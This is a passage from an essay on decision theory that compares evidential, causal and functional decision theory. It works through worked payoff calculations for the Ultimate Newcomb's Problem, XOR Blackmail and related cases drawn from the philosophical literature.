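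The same contrast appears if one party copies the other. If a clerk at the lottery reads the number in box B and puts it on the screen, the agent's choice predicts the lottery's number even with the screen covered, so EDT and FDT agents should both two-box. If Omega copies the lottery's number whenever it can do so without making a wrong prediction, as Soares assumes, the choice doesn't predict the lottery's number once the screen is covered. An agent looking at two identical numbers can't tell which was copied from the other, so she has to know it from the description of the game.

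### When the game requires a match

In *The Interrupted Ultimate Newcomb's Problem*, the agent is walking to the boxes when she passes a flashing sign announcing an independent scenario. Omega explains that it won't use her solution to this problem when it predicts her in others, so she can two-box here and still one-box in Newcomb's problem. The post suggests that this makes two-boxing reasonable, because she can take the match between the numbers as given without worrying about how rare it was.

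The sign alone doesn't achieve this, because a promise about other problems doesn't stop Omega from predicting what you do in the current one. One commenter imagined hearing the same promise before a Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. You find box B empty and take the $1,000, thinking that this can't hurt any other version of you. But the box is empty because Omega predicted that you would do this.

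The poster then explained that the problem was also meant to differ in that the game takes place only if the numbers match. In Yudkowsky's version, a one-boxer still plays on days when the lottery draws a composite number, and she leaves with $3,000,000. Under the poster's rule, she doesn't play on those days.

If Omega never errs, a one-boxer plays only when the lottery's number is prime, on a fraction (1 − p)m of days, and a two-boxer plays only when it is composite, on a fraction pm of days. Their earnings depend on whether the lottery still pays on days without a game.

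If the lottery pays only when the game takes place, the averages per day are:

One-boxing: (1 − p)m × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: pm × $2,001,000

The m cancels when you compare the two choices. Two-boxing earns more if p × 2,001 is greater than (1 − p) × 1,000, so p must be above 1,000/3,001, or about 1/3.

If the lottery pays whether or not there is a game, both players collect $2,000,000p from it on average. The game itself then brings in only Omega's million for a one-boxer and the $1,000 in box A for a two-boxer:

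One-boxing: $2,000,000p + (1 − p)m × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: $2,000,000p + pm × $1,000

One-boxing earns more if (1 − p) × 1,000 is greater than p, which is true when p is below 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. The table shows both versions with m = 1.

| p | One-boxing, lottery pays only with a game | Two-boxing, lottery pays only with a game | One-boxing, lottery always pays | Two-boxing, lottery always pays |
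|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $800,000 | $400,200 | $1,200,000 | $400,200 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $1,000,500 | $1,500,000 | $1,000,500 |
| 0.88 | $120,000 | $1,760,880 | $1,880,000 | $1,760,880 |

One formula covers both versions. If the lottery pays out on a fraction r of the winning days without a game, two-boxing earns more when p is above 1/(3.001 − 2r). Setting r to 0 gives the first threshold, and setting it to 1 gives the second. If r is 1/2, the threshold is almost exactly 1/2.

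Nesov advised two-boxing in this variant. The poster checked this advice for p = 0.5 and concluded that a two-boxer would get into half the games and make twice the money. They were right about that case, and about a lottery over four-digit numbers, as long as the lottery pays only when there is a game. If p were 0.2, their advice would be wrong, because a two-boxer would get into too few games.

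An EDT agent who finds herself in the game two-boxes in every row of the table, because she has seen that the numbers match and Omega never errs. An FDT agent chooses whichever act earns more on average. If she faces both versions, the rows allow six comparisons, and she two-boxes in two of them, when p is 0.5 or 0.88 and the lottery pays only with a game.

She sometimes two-boxes in this variant, which shows a limit of the removal test. Before anyone invites her to play, her choice is no evidence about today's lottery number, so the variant fails the test just as Yudkowsky's problem does. But her choice affects whether she gets to play, and getting to play can be worth more than Omega's million.

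### Waiting for a match

A commenter on Soares's restatement suggested that Omega might wait until the next day and try again if the lottery number didn't suit its prediction. Nobody would ever see two different numbers, and the commenter thought that an agent could then act as though her choice affected the lottery number, even though it is random on any given day.

This is right if each agent plays exactly once and the lottery pays only in the game. A one-boxer waits for a prime and gets $1,000,000, while a two-boxer waits for a composite and gets $2,001,000. The value of p affects only how long they wait. With p at 0.2 and m at 1, a two-boxer waits five days on average and a one-boxer 1.25 days. If they start a new wait after every game, the delay matters again, and the two-boxer averages $400,200 a day and the one-boxer $800,000, as in the table.

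They influence which draw of the lottery Omega uses, but not the draws themselves. Huw Price and Ken Wharton, who want to explain correlations in quantum physics, call this sort of link "connection across a constrained collider". A collider is a common effect of two or more causes. *Why entanglement?* (2022) introduces the idea by comparing a game in which someone discards the unwanted results with a game rigged so that none occur.

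*Bell Correlations as Selection Artefacts* (2023) applies the idea to Death in Damascus. Suppose Fate requires the traveller and Death to meet. If the traveller had gone to the other city, Death would have been there instead, so in effect the traveller controls where Death goes. *A Mechanism for Entanglement?* (2024) points out that in gaining this control, he loses any say in whether they meet. *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (2026) attributes the link to both the common effect's dependence on the two choices and the fact that something holds that effect fixed.

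The match in Yudkowsky's problem depends on both numbers, but nothing in the problem guarantees it. One commenter on *The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* argued that the thought experiment itself guarantees it. The commenter would one-box if told only that there were many games to play, but thought that a guaranteed match gave the player some hidden control over the lottery, since the story couldn't have happened otherwise. That would be a good argument if the agent were sure to face a match, but Yudkowsky's agent has played a few thousand games without one, and the lottery paid her in many of them.

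### Choosing who gets to play

The poster of the Interrupted problem also described the selection from Omega's side. Omega keeps the number 1033, simulates many people, and poses the problem only to those whose predicted choice fits the number. To the player, it seems as if she could make 1033 composite by two-boxing, and the versions of her who would have chosen differently never take part, "so who cares?"

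A player who wants money should care whom Omega leaves out, because she might be one of them. Since 1033 is prime, Omega invites only one-boxers, and a committed two-boxer gets nothing. But she doesn't know beforehand that the number will be prime. Going by the proportion of primes near 1033, she thinks it has about an 86% chance of being composite. If the lottery pays only when there is a game, committing to two-boxing is then worth about $1.72 million to her, and committing to one-boxing about $140,000. Two-boxing is a reasonable bet that loses in this case because Omega doesn't invite her to play.

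Nesov has an example that combines copying with this kind of selection. Copies of an agent write an integer on blackboards in distant rooms numbered 1 to 5 on the outside. A room contains a copy only if the room's number is within 1 of the integer. If the copies write 3, there are copies in rooms 2, 3 and 4. If they would write 7, all the rooms are empty.

The blackboards match because the copies run the same procedure, as in Carlsmith's case. The integer on the blackboard is also evidence about the number on the door, but only for someone who already knows the room is occupied. Writing a 3 determines which rooms are occupied and doesn't change the number on any door.

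Suppose we add to Nesov's example that each copy receives her room number in dollars. A copy who wants good news about her own room should write 6, because then only room 5 is occupied and she gets $5. But if the copies write 4, rooms 3, 4 and 5 are occupied and the copies get $12 in total.

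## Whether to judge a choice before or after the coincidence is known

Before she looks at the lottery's screen, an EDT agent would rather be someone who one-boxes on a match, because such people earn more over many games. Once she sees a match, she would rather take both boxes. Her values haven't changed, and by her own standard she reasoned correctly both times. So the verdict on her choice depends on whether one judges it from before or after she saw the match. Philosophers have debated this using other examples in which an agent learns something that ties her act to an event she can't influence.

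### Yankees v. Red Sox

In one of these examples, from *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007), Mary follows EDT and bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90% of the games. Before each game, she has to pick one of two bets.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | Gain $1 | Lose $2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | Lose $1 | Gain $2 |

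If she has nothing else to go on, she bets on the Yankees:

Yankees: 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70

Red Sox: 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70

But just before she bets, a perfect predictor of her bets and of the games tells her whether she will win. "You will win" means that the team she backs will match the team that wins. If she hears this, she expects to win $1 by betting on the Yankees and $2 by betting on the Red Sox. If she hears that she will lose, she expects to lose $2 on the Yankees but only $1 on the Red Sox. The Red Sox bet looks a dollar better in both cases, so she makes it every time and loses an average of 70 cents a game. If she had ignored the predictor and bet on the Yankees every time, she would have gained an average of 70 cents a game.

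Mary's bet doesn't influence the game. It is evidence about the result only because the announcement depends on both the bet and the result, much as a match depends on both numbers. Her case is more extreme than the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem in that she changes her mind whatever she hears, whereas Yudkowsky's agent does so only if the numbers match.

Arntzenius thinks a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee a change in preference like Mary's. He proposes that how strongly you want something now should equal the average of how strongly you expect to want it after learning more. Your better-informed future self is like a friend who shared your beliefs and values, then learned something new and could only give you advice. You would take that friend's advice. Mary breaks Arntzenius's rule because she now prefers the Yankees bet by $1.40 but knows she will soon prefer the other bet by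 $1.

In the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem, an agent's preference before she learns whether the numbers match can equal the average of her preferences afterward. Let p be 0.5 and m be 1, and compare always one-boxing with two-boxing only on a match. Beforehand, the agent prefers always one-boxing by $499,500. If she sees a match, she prefers the other policy by $1,001,000, and if she sees no match, she prefers always one-boxing by $2,000,000. The two observations are equally likely, so her later preferences average to $499,500 in favor of always one-boxing. She still loses money, because she one-boxes under both policies when the numbers don't match, so her stronger preference in that case doesn't change what she does.

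Arntzenius says that a CDT agent would bet on the Yankees every time, but he assumes in a footnote that she has no beliefs about which bet she will make. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), shows that CDT's advice can change without this assumption. Suppose she is sure she will bet on the Yankees and then hears that she will lose. She should conclude that the Red Sox will win, so CDT favours betting on them. But if she becomes sure that she will bet on the Red Sox, she should conclude that the Yankees will win, and CDT favours the Yankees again. The example is therefore a better argument for deciding before the announcement than for CDT.

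### The replies on behalf of EDT

Ahmed and Price (2011) make two objections in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*. They first object that the example is subtly incoherent, relying on the philosopher Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe she can affect the past.

Such a predictor may be unable to make a true announcement. Suppose Mary resolves to bet on the Yankees if she hears that she will win, and on the Red Sox if she hears that she will lose. If the Red Sox are going to win today, both announcements would be false. Omega can avoid this problem by putting a different number in box B, but Mary's predictor has only two possible announcements, so it can be sure of telling the truth only if she makes the same bet whichever one she hears. The two bettors whose earnings Arntzenius compares both do so, so the problem doesn't affect his arithmetic, but it does mean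 that Mary can't regard every possible response as open to her.

Their second objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. Wells accepts this objection and explains that EDT recommends the Red Sox only to someone who has heard an announcement. Among people who have heard the same announcement, those who bet on the Red Sox do better.

| | Told they will win | Told they will lose | Group total |
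|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Yankees bettors | 900 gain $1 each | 100 lose $2 each | $700 gained |
| 1,000 Red Sox bettors | 100 gain $2 each | 900 lose $1 each | $700 lost |

The Red Sox bettors are a dollar ahead in each of the first two columns and $1,400 behind in the last. An evidentialist says that Mary should judge her bet by the column she is in. Two-boxers who see that the numbers match can likewise say that they should judge their choice by the cases in which the numbers match.

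Arif Ahmed defends this way of counting in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. According to Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?*, which reviews part of the book, Ahmed holds that a choice is foreseeably worse only if the agent can tell that it is worse from the evidence she has when she chooses. Someone who knows she will win her bet can foresee that the Red Sox bet pays more. By this standard, an EDT agent who two-boxes when the numbers match doesn't foreseeably do worse either.

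No observation could make her do foreseeably worse in this sense. David Lewis explained why in a 1981 paper also called *Why Ain'cha Rich?*. He tried to describe a predictor who convincingly announces a reward for whichever choice EDT counts as irrational, but found the story contradictory, because the announcement would make that choice rational according to EDT. To show that EDT loses money, a critic therefore has to judge it from an earlier moment or over many games. Schwarz objects that Ahmed's standard amounts to asking whether a decision rule agrees with EDT, and that the argument therefore assumes its conclusion.

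In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow (2021) explains on behalf of CDT why the evidentialist's choice can look attractive. In one of his examples, two boxes contain the same amount of money, $100 each if a reliable predictor expected you to take the left one and $10 each otherwise. EDT requires you to take the left box, even though you know the right one contains the same amount. According to Gallow, you control how confident you are that the boxes contain $100, and you mistake this for control over the money. The two-boxer who sees a match is in a similar position, because two-boxing would raise her confidence that the number is composite without changing the number.

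### Looking into box B

Arntzenius also describes a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. EDT and CDT agents take both boxes whatever they see, so they usually find box B empty. People who would leave the $1,000 behind usually find the million. Arntzenius calls these people insane and denies that their wealth shows they are rational.

Suppose the predictor fills box B if it expects an agent to one-box on seeing it full, and it is right 99.9% of the time. The occasional errors are useful because if the predictor never erred, an agent who was sure to take both boxes would never see box B full, and EDT would give no recommendation for that case.

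| Policy | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| One-box whatever she sees | $999,000 |
| One-box only if box B is full | $999,001 |
| Two-box whatever she sees | $2,000 |

An agent who sees the million gets $1,001,000 by two-boxing and $1,000,000 by one-boxing. EDT and CDT agents two-box and an FDT agent one-boxes, so the theories disagree in the same way as they do when the numbers match. This is why people who discussed Yudkowsky's problem asked what it added to the transparent version, which has no lottery, prime numbers or coincidence.

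The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem gives the EDT agent a different reason to two-box. In the transparent problem, seeing into box B removes the evidence that her choice would have given her, so she has only the $1,000 left to consider. In the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem, seeing that the numbers match creates new evidence, and she two-boxes mainly because of it. If box A were empty, she would have no reason to two-box in the transparent problem, but she would still have a strong one after a match. The transparent problem shows that someone who chooses after looking can do worse than someone who keeps to a policy, which counts against CDT as much as against EDT. Only the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem also tests whether an agent should act on a correlation that her own observation produced.

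### XOR Blackmail

XOR Blackmail tests the same thing without a lottery. Isaacs and Levinstein credit it to Soares and Benja Fallenstein, who published it in 2015, and Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, discuss it at length. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether this is true and sends her a letter if exactly one of these statements holds ("XOR" is the logician's name for "one or the other but not both"):

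- she has no termites, and she will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter
- she has termites, and she will not pay

An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because if she pays, she almost certainly has no termites and loses $1,000, whereas if she refuses, she almost certainly has them and loses $1,000,000. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying doesn't get rid of termites.

Let t be the probability that she has termites, and suppose that the predictor never errs.

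| Policy | Termites | No termites | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if a letter comes | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $1,000,000t + $1,000(1 − t) |
| Refuse if a letter comes | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $1,000,000t |

Both homeowners have termites equally often. The one who pays gets her letters when her house is sound, and the one who refuses gets hers when it isn't, much as one-boxers see their matches on prime days and two-boxers on composite days. (Levinstein and Soares make the gap between the two policies a full $1,000, apparently because they charge the first homeowner even when no letter comes. Refusing is better on either calculation.)

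CDT agrees with EDT after a match but opposes it here, because paying costs money, whereas taking both boxes brings in $1,000. Someone who thinks EDT is right after a match because CDT agrees with it should notice that EDT gives the same kind of advice here without that support. Some readers may still be tempted to pay, as EDT advises, but Levinstein and Soares expect the temptation to fade once readers see that paying only changes the conditions under which the letter comes.

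### Torture

Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR Blackmail counts against EDT, but they prefer an example without an exotic predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round he sees a red or green light, which is red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails and 10% of the time if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red too. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

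John sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% sure that he will be tortured. If he does pay, the sequence of lights is either red then red, or green then red. After two reds the chance of torture is still 90%, because the second light was bound to be red and so adds no evidence. After green then red it is 50%, because the two lights cancel out. He doesn't know which round he is in, so if he pays, his probability of torture is between 50% and 90%. EDT therefore recommends paying, although he can't affect the coin.

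In 2,000 repetitions, with 1,000 heads and 1,000 tails, he would see these numbers of red lights on average:

| | Red lights before torture | Red lights before release | Share before torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| John never pays | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |
| John pays on red | 1,890 | 290 | 86.7% |

The captors torture him 1,000 times either way. Paying adds 90 red lights to each group, which makes each red light slightly less alarming. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a company that forecasts your migraines to send you false alarms as well.

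The argument depends on a disputed rule about self-locating belief, or belief about who or when you are. The Relevance Limiting Thesis holds that such evidence shouldn't change your probability for an ordinary fact, such as how a coin landed. John would then learn from the light only that he sees red at least once. He is equally likely to see red at least once whether or not he is someone who pays, and his probability of torture would be about 84% either way, so even an EDT agent would keep the dollar.

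Most people who work on the subject reject this rule, but Isaacs and Levinstein also have a version that avoids the dispute. A second coin decides which light is bright and which is dim, so John never has the same experience twice and the rule doesn't apply. His probability of torture is then 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he doesn't.

Torture resembles the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem less closely than XOR Blackmail does, because nobody predicts John and he pays to change how often he gets a signal. But it rules out two defenses of EDT. Ellery Eells's argument that an agent already knows what her choice would reveal doesn't apply, because what matters is whether John actually pays. Nor can EDT be defended on the grounds that the payment protects John from a bad decision later, because it doesn't.

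### A light set by a coin and a forecast

Wells has an example that is closer to a match. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice in a box. The agent has to take the box, but she may either pay $3,000 for it or have it free. A predictor then forecasts which she will do and sets a light:

- on, if the box holds the cheque and the forecast is that she will take it free
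- off, if it holds the invoice and the forecast is that she will pay
- on or off by the toss of another coin in the other two cases

The light depends on both the box and the forecast, as a match depends on both numbers. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, an EDT agent who has seen the light gets these values:

| | Paying $3,000 | Taking the box free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $2,900 | $2,700 |
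| Light off | −$3,700 | −$3,900 |

The EDT agent pays in both cases and loses an average of $2,000 a game, while someone who takes the box without paying gains an average of $1,000. If the EDT agent can pay $2,000 not to see the light, then under EDT she should. She then takes the box for free, but the $2,000 payment leaves her with an average loss of $1,000. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains an average of $1,000.

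Wells thinks this comparison is fair because the coin gives everyone the same chance of a cheque. In Newcomb's problem the predictor gives one-boxers better boxes, so Wells doesn't count their wealth as a sign of good judgement. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) reports Ahmed's reply that the two agents are in different positions from the start, because each knows which theory she will follow after seeing the light. Weatherson answers that the same reasoning would make the comparison in Newcomb's problem unfair too, since one-boxers believe that box B is full and two-boxers believe that it is empty.

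By Wells's standard, the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem doesn't count against EDT. An EDT agent who sees a match and leaves with $2,001,000 has taken all the money available from her boxes and the lottery. A one-boxer with the same lottery draw gets $3,000,000, even though she leaves $1,000 behind, because Omega put a prime in her box. Gallow defends a similar idea in *Riches and Rationality*, that the sign of rationality is creating wealth in the long run, not simply having it.

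### Which games count as the same choice

Schwarz argues that comparisons of earnings always beg the question. He imagines a dinner at which supporters of CDT choose from a five-star menu while supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but this doesn't support CDT, because the two groups had different options. A comparison is informative only if people faced the same choice, and the theories disagree about when people face the same choice.

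Ahmed counts two choices as the same if the agents have the same information. Schwarz counts them as the same if the relevant facts outside the agents' control are the same. Supporters of FDT group together people who find different things in the boxes, as long as the general set-up is the same. Schwarz admits he can't justify his own method in a way an opponent would have to accept, and he thinks the others can't justify theirs that way either.

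In the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem, each method gives a different result. The table compares people who always one-box with people who always two-box.

| What the players have in common | Who earns more | Usual difference |
|---|---|---|
| Both see a match | Two-boxers | $1,001,000 |
| Both have the same two numbers | Two-boxers | $1,000 |
| Both have the same lottery draw | One-boxers | $999,000 |

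The first row uses Ahmed's method, the second Schwarz's and the third FDT's. A one-boxer and a two-boxer can have the same number in box B only if Omega mispredicted one of them, so the second row describes very few real pairs of players. Schwarz wouldn't mind this, because he is asking what each player could have got from the boxes in front of her.

Weatherson attacks comparisons of earnings from another direction, with a game in which they favour one theory or another for irrelevant reasons. A fair coin lands, and the player sees it and says "Up" or "Down". A demon who hasn't seen the coin, but has predicted her plan for both results, then guesses how it landed. If her plan is to say the same thing either way, the demon guesses at random. These are her winnings in units of value:

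| Coin and choice | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone says "Up" on heads. On tails, an EDT agent expects 44 from "Down", because the demon will have foreseen that answer and will guess correctly. She expects an average of 34 from "Up", so she says "Down", and she earns 42 on average across heads and tails. Someone who always says "Up" earns 127, because the demon can't work out when the coin has landed heads. One version of CDT, which Gallow defends, recommends always saying "Up".

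If the prize were less than 60 instead of 400, the EDT agent would earn more. But that prize is available only on heads, and the two theories disagree only about what to do on tails. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't consistently use earnings to argue for EDT. He exempts theories such as FDT from this criticism because they don't claim to judge a choice only by what can still happen afterwards, though he has other doubts about them.

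Schwarz agrees that if you could choose your way of deciding before the predictor acts, you should become a one-boxer. The remaining dispute is whether this gives you a reason to one-box after the predictor has acted and you have seen the result.

### An evidentialist who evaluates policies

An evidentialist can answer that it does, by applying her formula to policies before she observes anything. For a policy π, the formula becomes:

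EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) × U(o)

The expected value is no longer conditioned on the observation x, so the match is now part of the outcome. Always one-boxing has the highest value, exceeding the policy of two-boxing only on a match by $999,000pm, as before, so she takes one box when she sees a match. She still believes that the number is almost certainly prime, as the principle of total evidence requires, but she doesn't use that belief to revise her choice.

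Evaluating policies changes EDT's answer in each of the other cases too.

| Case | EDT after observing | Average | EDT applied to policies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees v. Red Sox | Bet on the Red Sox | −$0.70 | Bet on the Yankees | $0.70 |
| Transparent boxes | Take both | $2,000 | Take one if box B is full | $999,001 |
| XOR Blackmail, t = 0.1 | Pay | −$100,900 | Refuse | −$100,000 |
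| Wells's light | Pay for the box | −$2,000 | Take it free | $1,000 |
| Weatherson's game | Down on tails | 42 | Always Up | 127 |
| Ultimate Newcomb, p = 0.5, m = 1 | Two-box on a match | $1,500,500 | Always one-box | $2,000,000 |

In the Torture case, the chance of torture is 50% under either policy, so John keeps his dollar.

This evidentialist differs from an FDT agent because she still counts every correlation between her policy and the world, whatever its source. In the smoking lesion problem, a policy of smoking is as much a sign of the lesion as smoking a single cigarette, so she gives up smoking, while an FDT agent doesn't. They agree about the matching numbers because the lottery's number is independent of her policy.

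An agent's decision theory must also specify how early to evaluate her choice. Under Christopher Meacham's Cohesive Decision Theory, as Isaacs and Levinstein describe it, an agent should follow the plan she would have chosen to commit to at the start of her life, before anyone had predicted anything about her.

### What an ordinary EDT agent would pay to bind herself

An EDT agent who will choose again after seeing the numbers can foresee that she will two-box if they match. Two-boxing on a match would cost her $999,000pm per game, so she should be willing to pay up to that amount for a device that forces her to one-box. With p at 0.5 and m at 1, that is $499,500.

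The EDT agent doesn't care whether the offer comes before or after Omega's prediction, as long as she hasn't looked at the screen and Omega foresaw how she would respond to the offer. A CDT agent would pay up to $999,000 a game to bind herself before the prediction, because doing so would cause Omega to choose a prime, but she would pay nothing afterward.

Once the EDT agent has seen a match, she would pay to have the device removed. At 99.9% accuracy, two-boxing now looks $999,000 better to her, so she would pay up to that amount if Omega could foresee the removal too. A merchant could therefore charge her for the device and again for its removal. Arntzenius describes a customer with the same weakness, who pays 10 cents today to change an order from orange juice to coffee and another 10 cents tomorrow to change it back. He notes that a customer who foresees this may refuse to pay the first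 time. The EDT agent should likewise pay only for a device that she can't later pay to remove.

She could also pay not to look. Wells calculates that in Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, an EDT agent would pay up to $799,000 to avoid seeing into box B.

Some philosophers think that losses like these don't count against a theory if they arise only for people who can't bind themselves. Wells replies that CDT agents in his example can't bind themselves either, and do better anyway. A defender of CDT can't give this reply in the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem, where CDT agents earn even less than EDT agents and have more to gain from binding themselves early. A defender of FDT can give it, because an FDT agent one-boxes when the numbers match without having to bind itself first.

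### When the number is plainly composite

Evaluating policies can lead an agent to give up money. Suppose she sees 1034 both on the screen and in the box. The number is even, so she knows without any calculation that it is composite and that the lottery has paid her $2,000,000. She can also take the $1,000 in box A. If she follows the policy of always one-boxing, she leaves it there, although she knows that Omega has made an error about her and that she can gain nothing by leaving the money.

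Schwarz would consider this a clear mistake, since he thinks practical rationality is about making the best of the situation you are in. Weatherson also thinks theories of this kind look worst when a usually reliable predictor is known to have erred.

Anyone defending the policy has to say that it earns more on average, even though it includes the refusal. Consider the days on which the lottery draws 1034, and let e again be the probability that Omega matches a number when a match would make its prediction wrong. An agent who would one-box on seeing two 1034s averages $3,000,000 − $1,000,000e on those days, while one who would two-box averages $3,000,000 − $999,000m. One-boxing is better as long as m is at least slightly larger than e, and m will be much larger if Omega is accurate and matches numbers at all often.

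If the agent kept the policy but made an exception for plainly composite numbers, it would cost her an average of $599,400 a game with m at 1. Of the 9,000 four-digit numbers, 5,400 are even or end in 5, and Omega could match any of them if she planned to two-box on them. An exception for plainly prime numbers such as 7 would cost nothing, because Omega could put a different prime in the box and she would still get her million. She would hardly ever use that exception, though, since she would see two 7s only when Omega had made an error.
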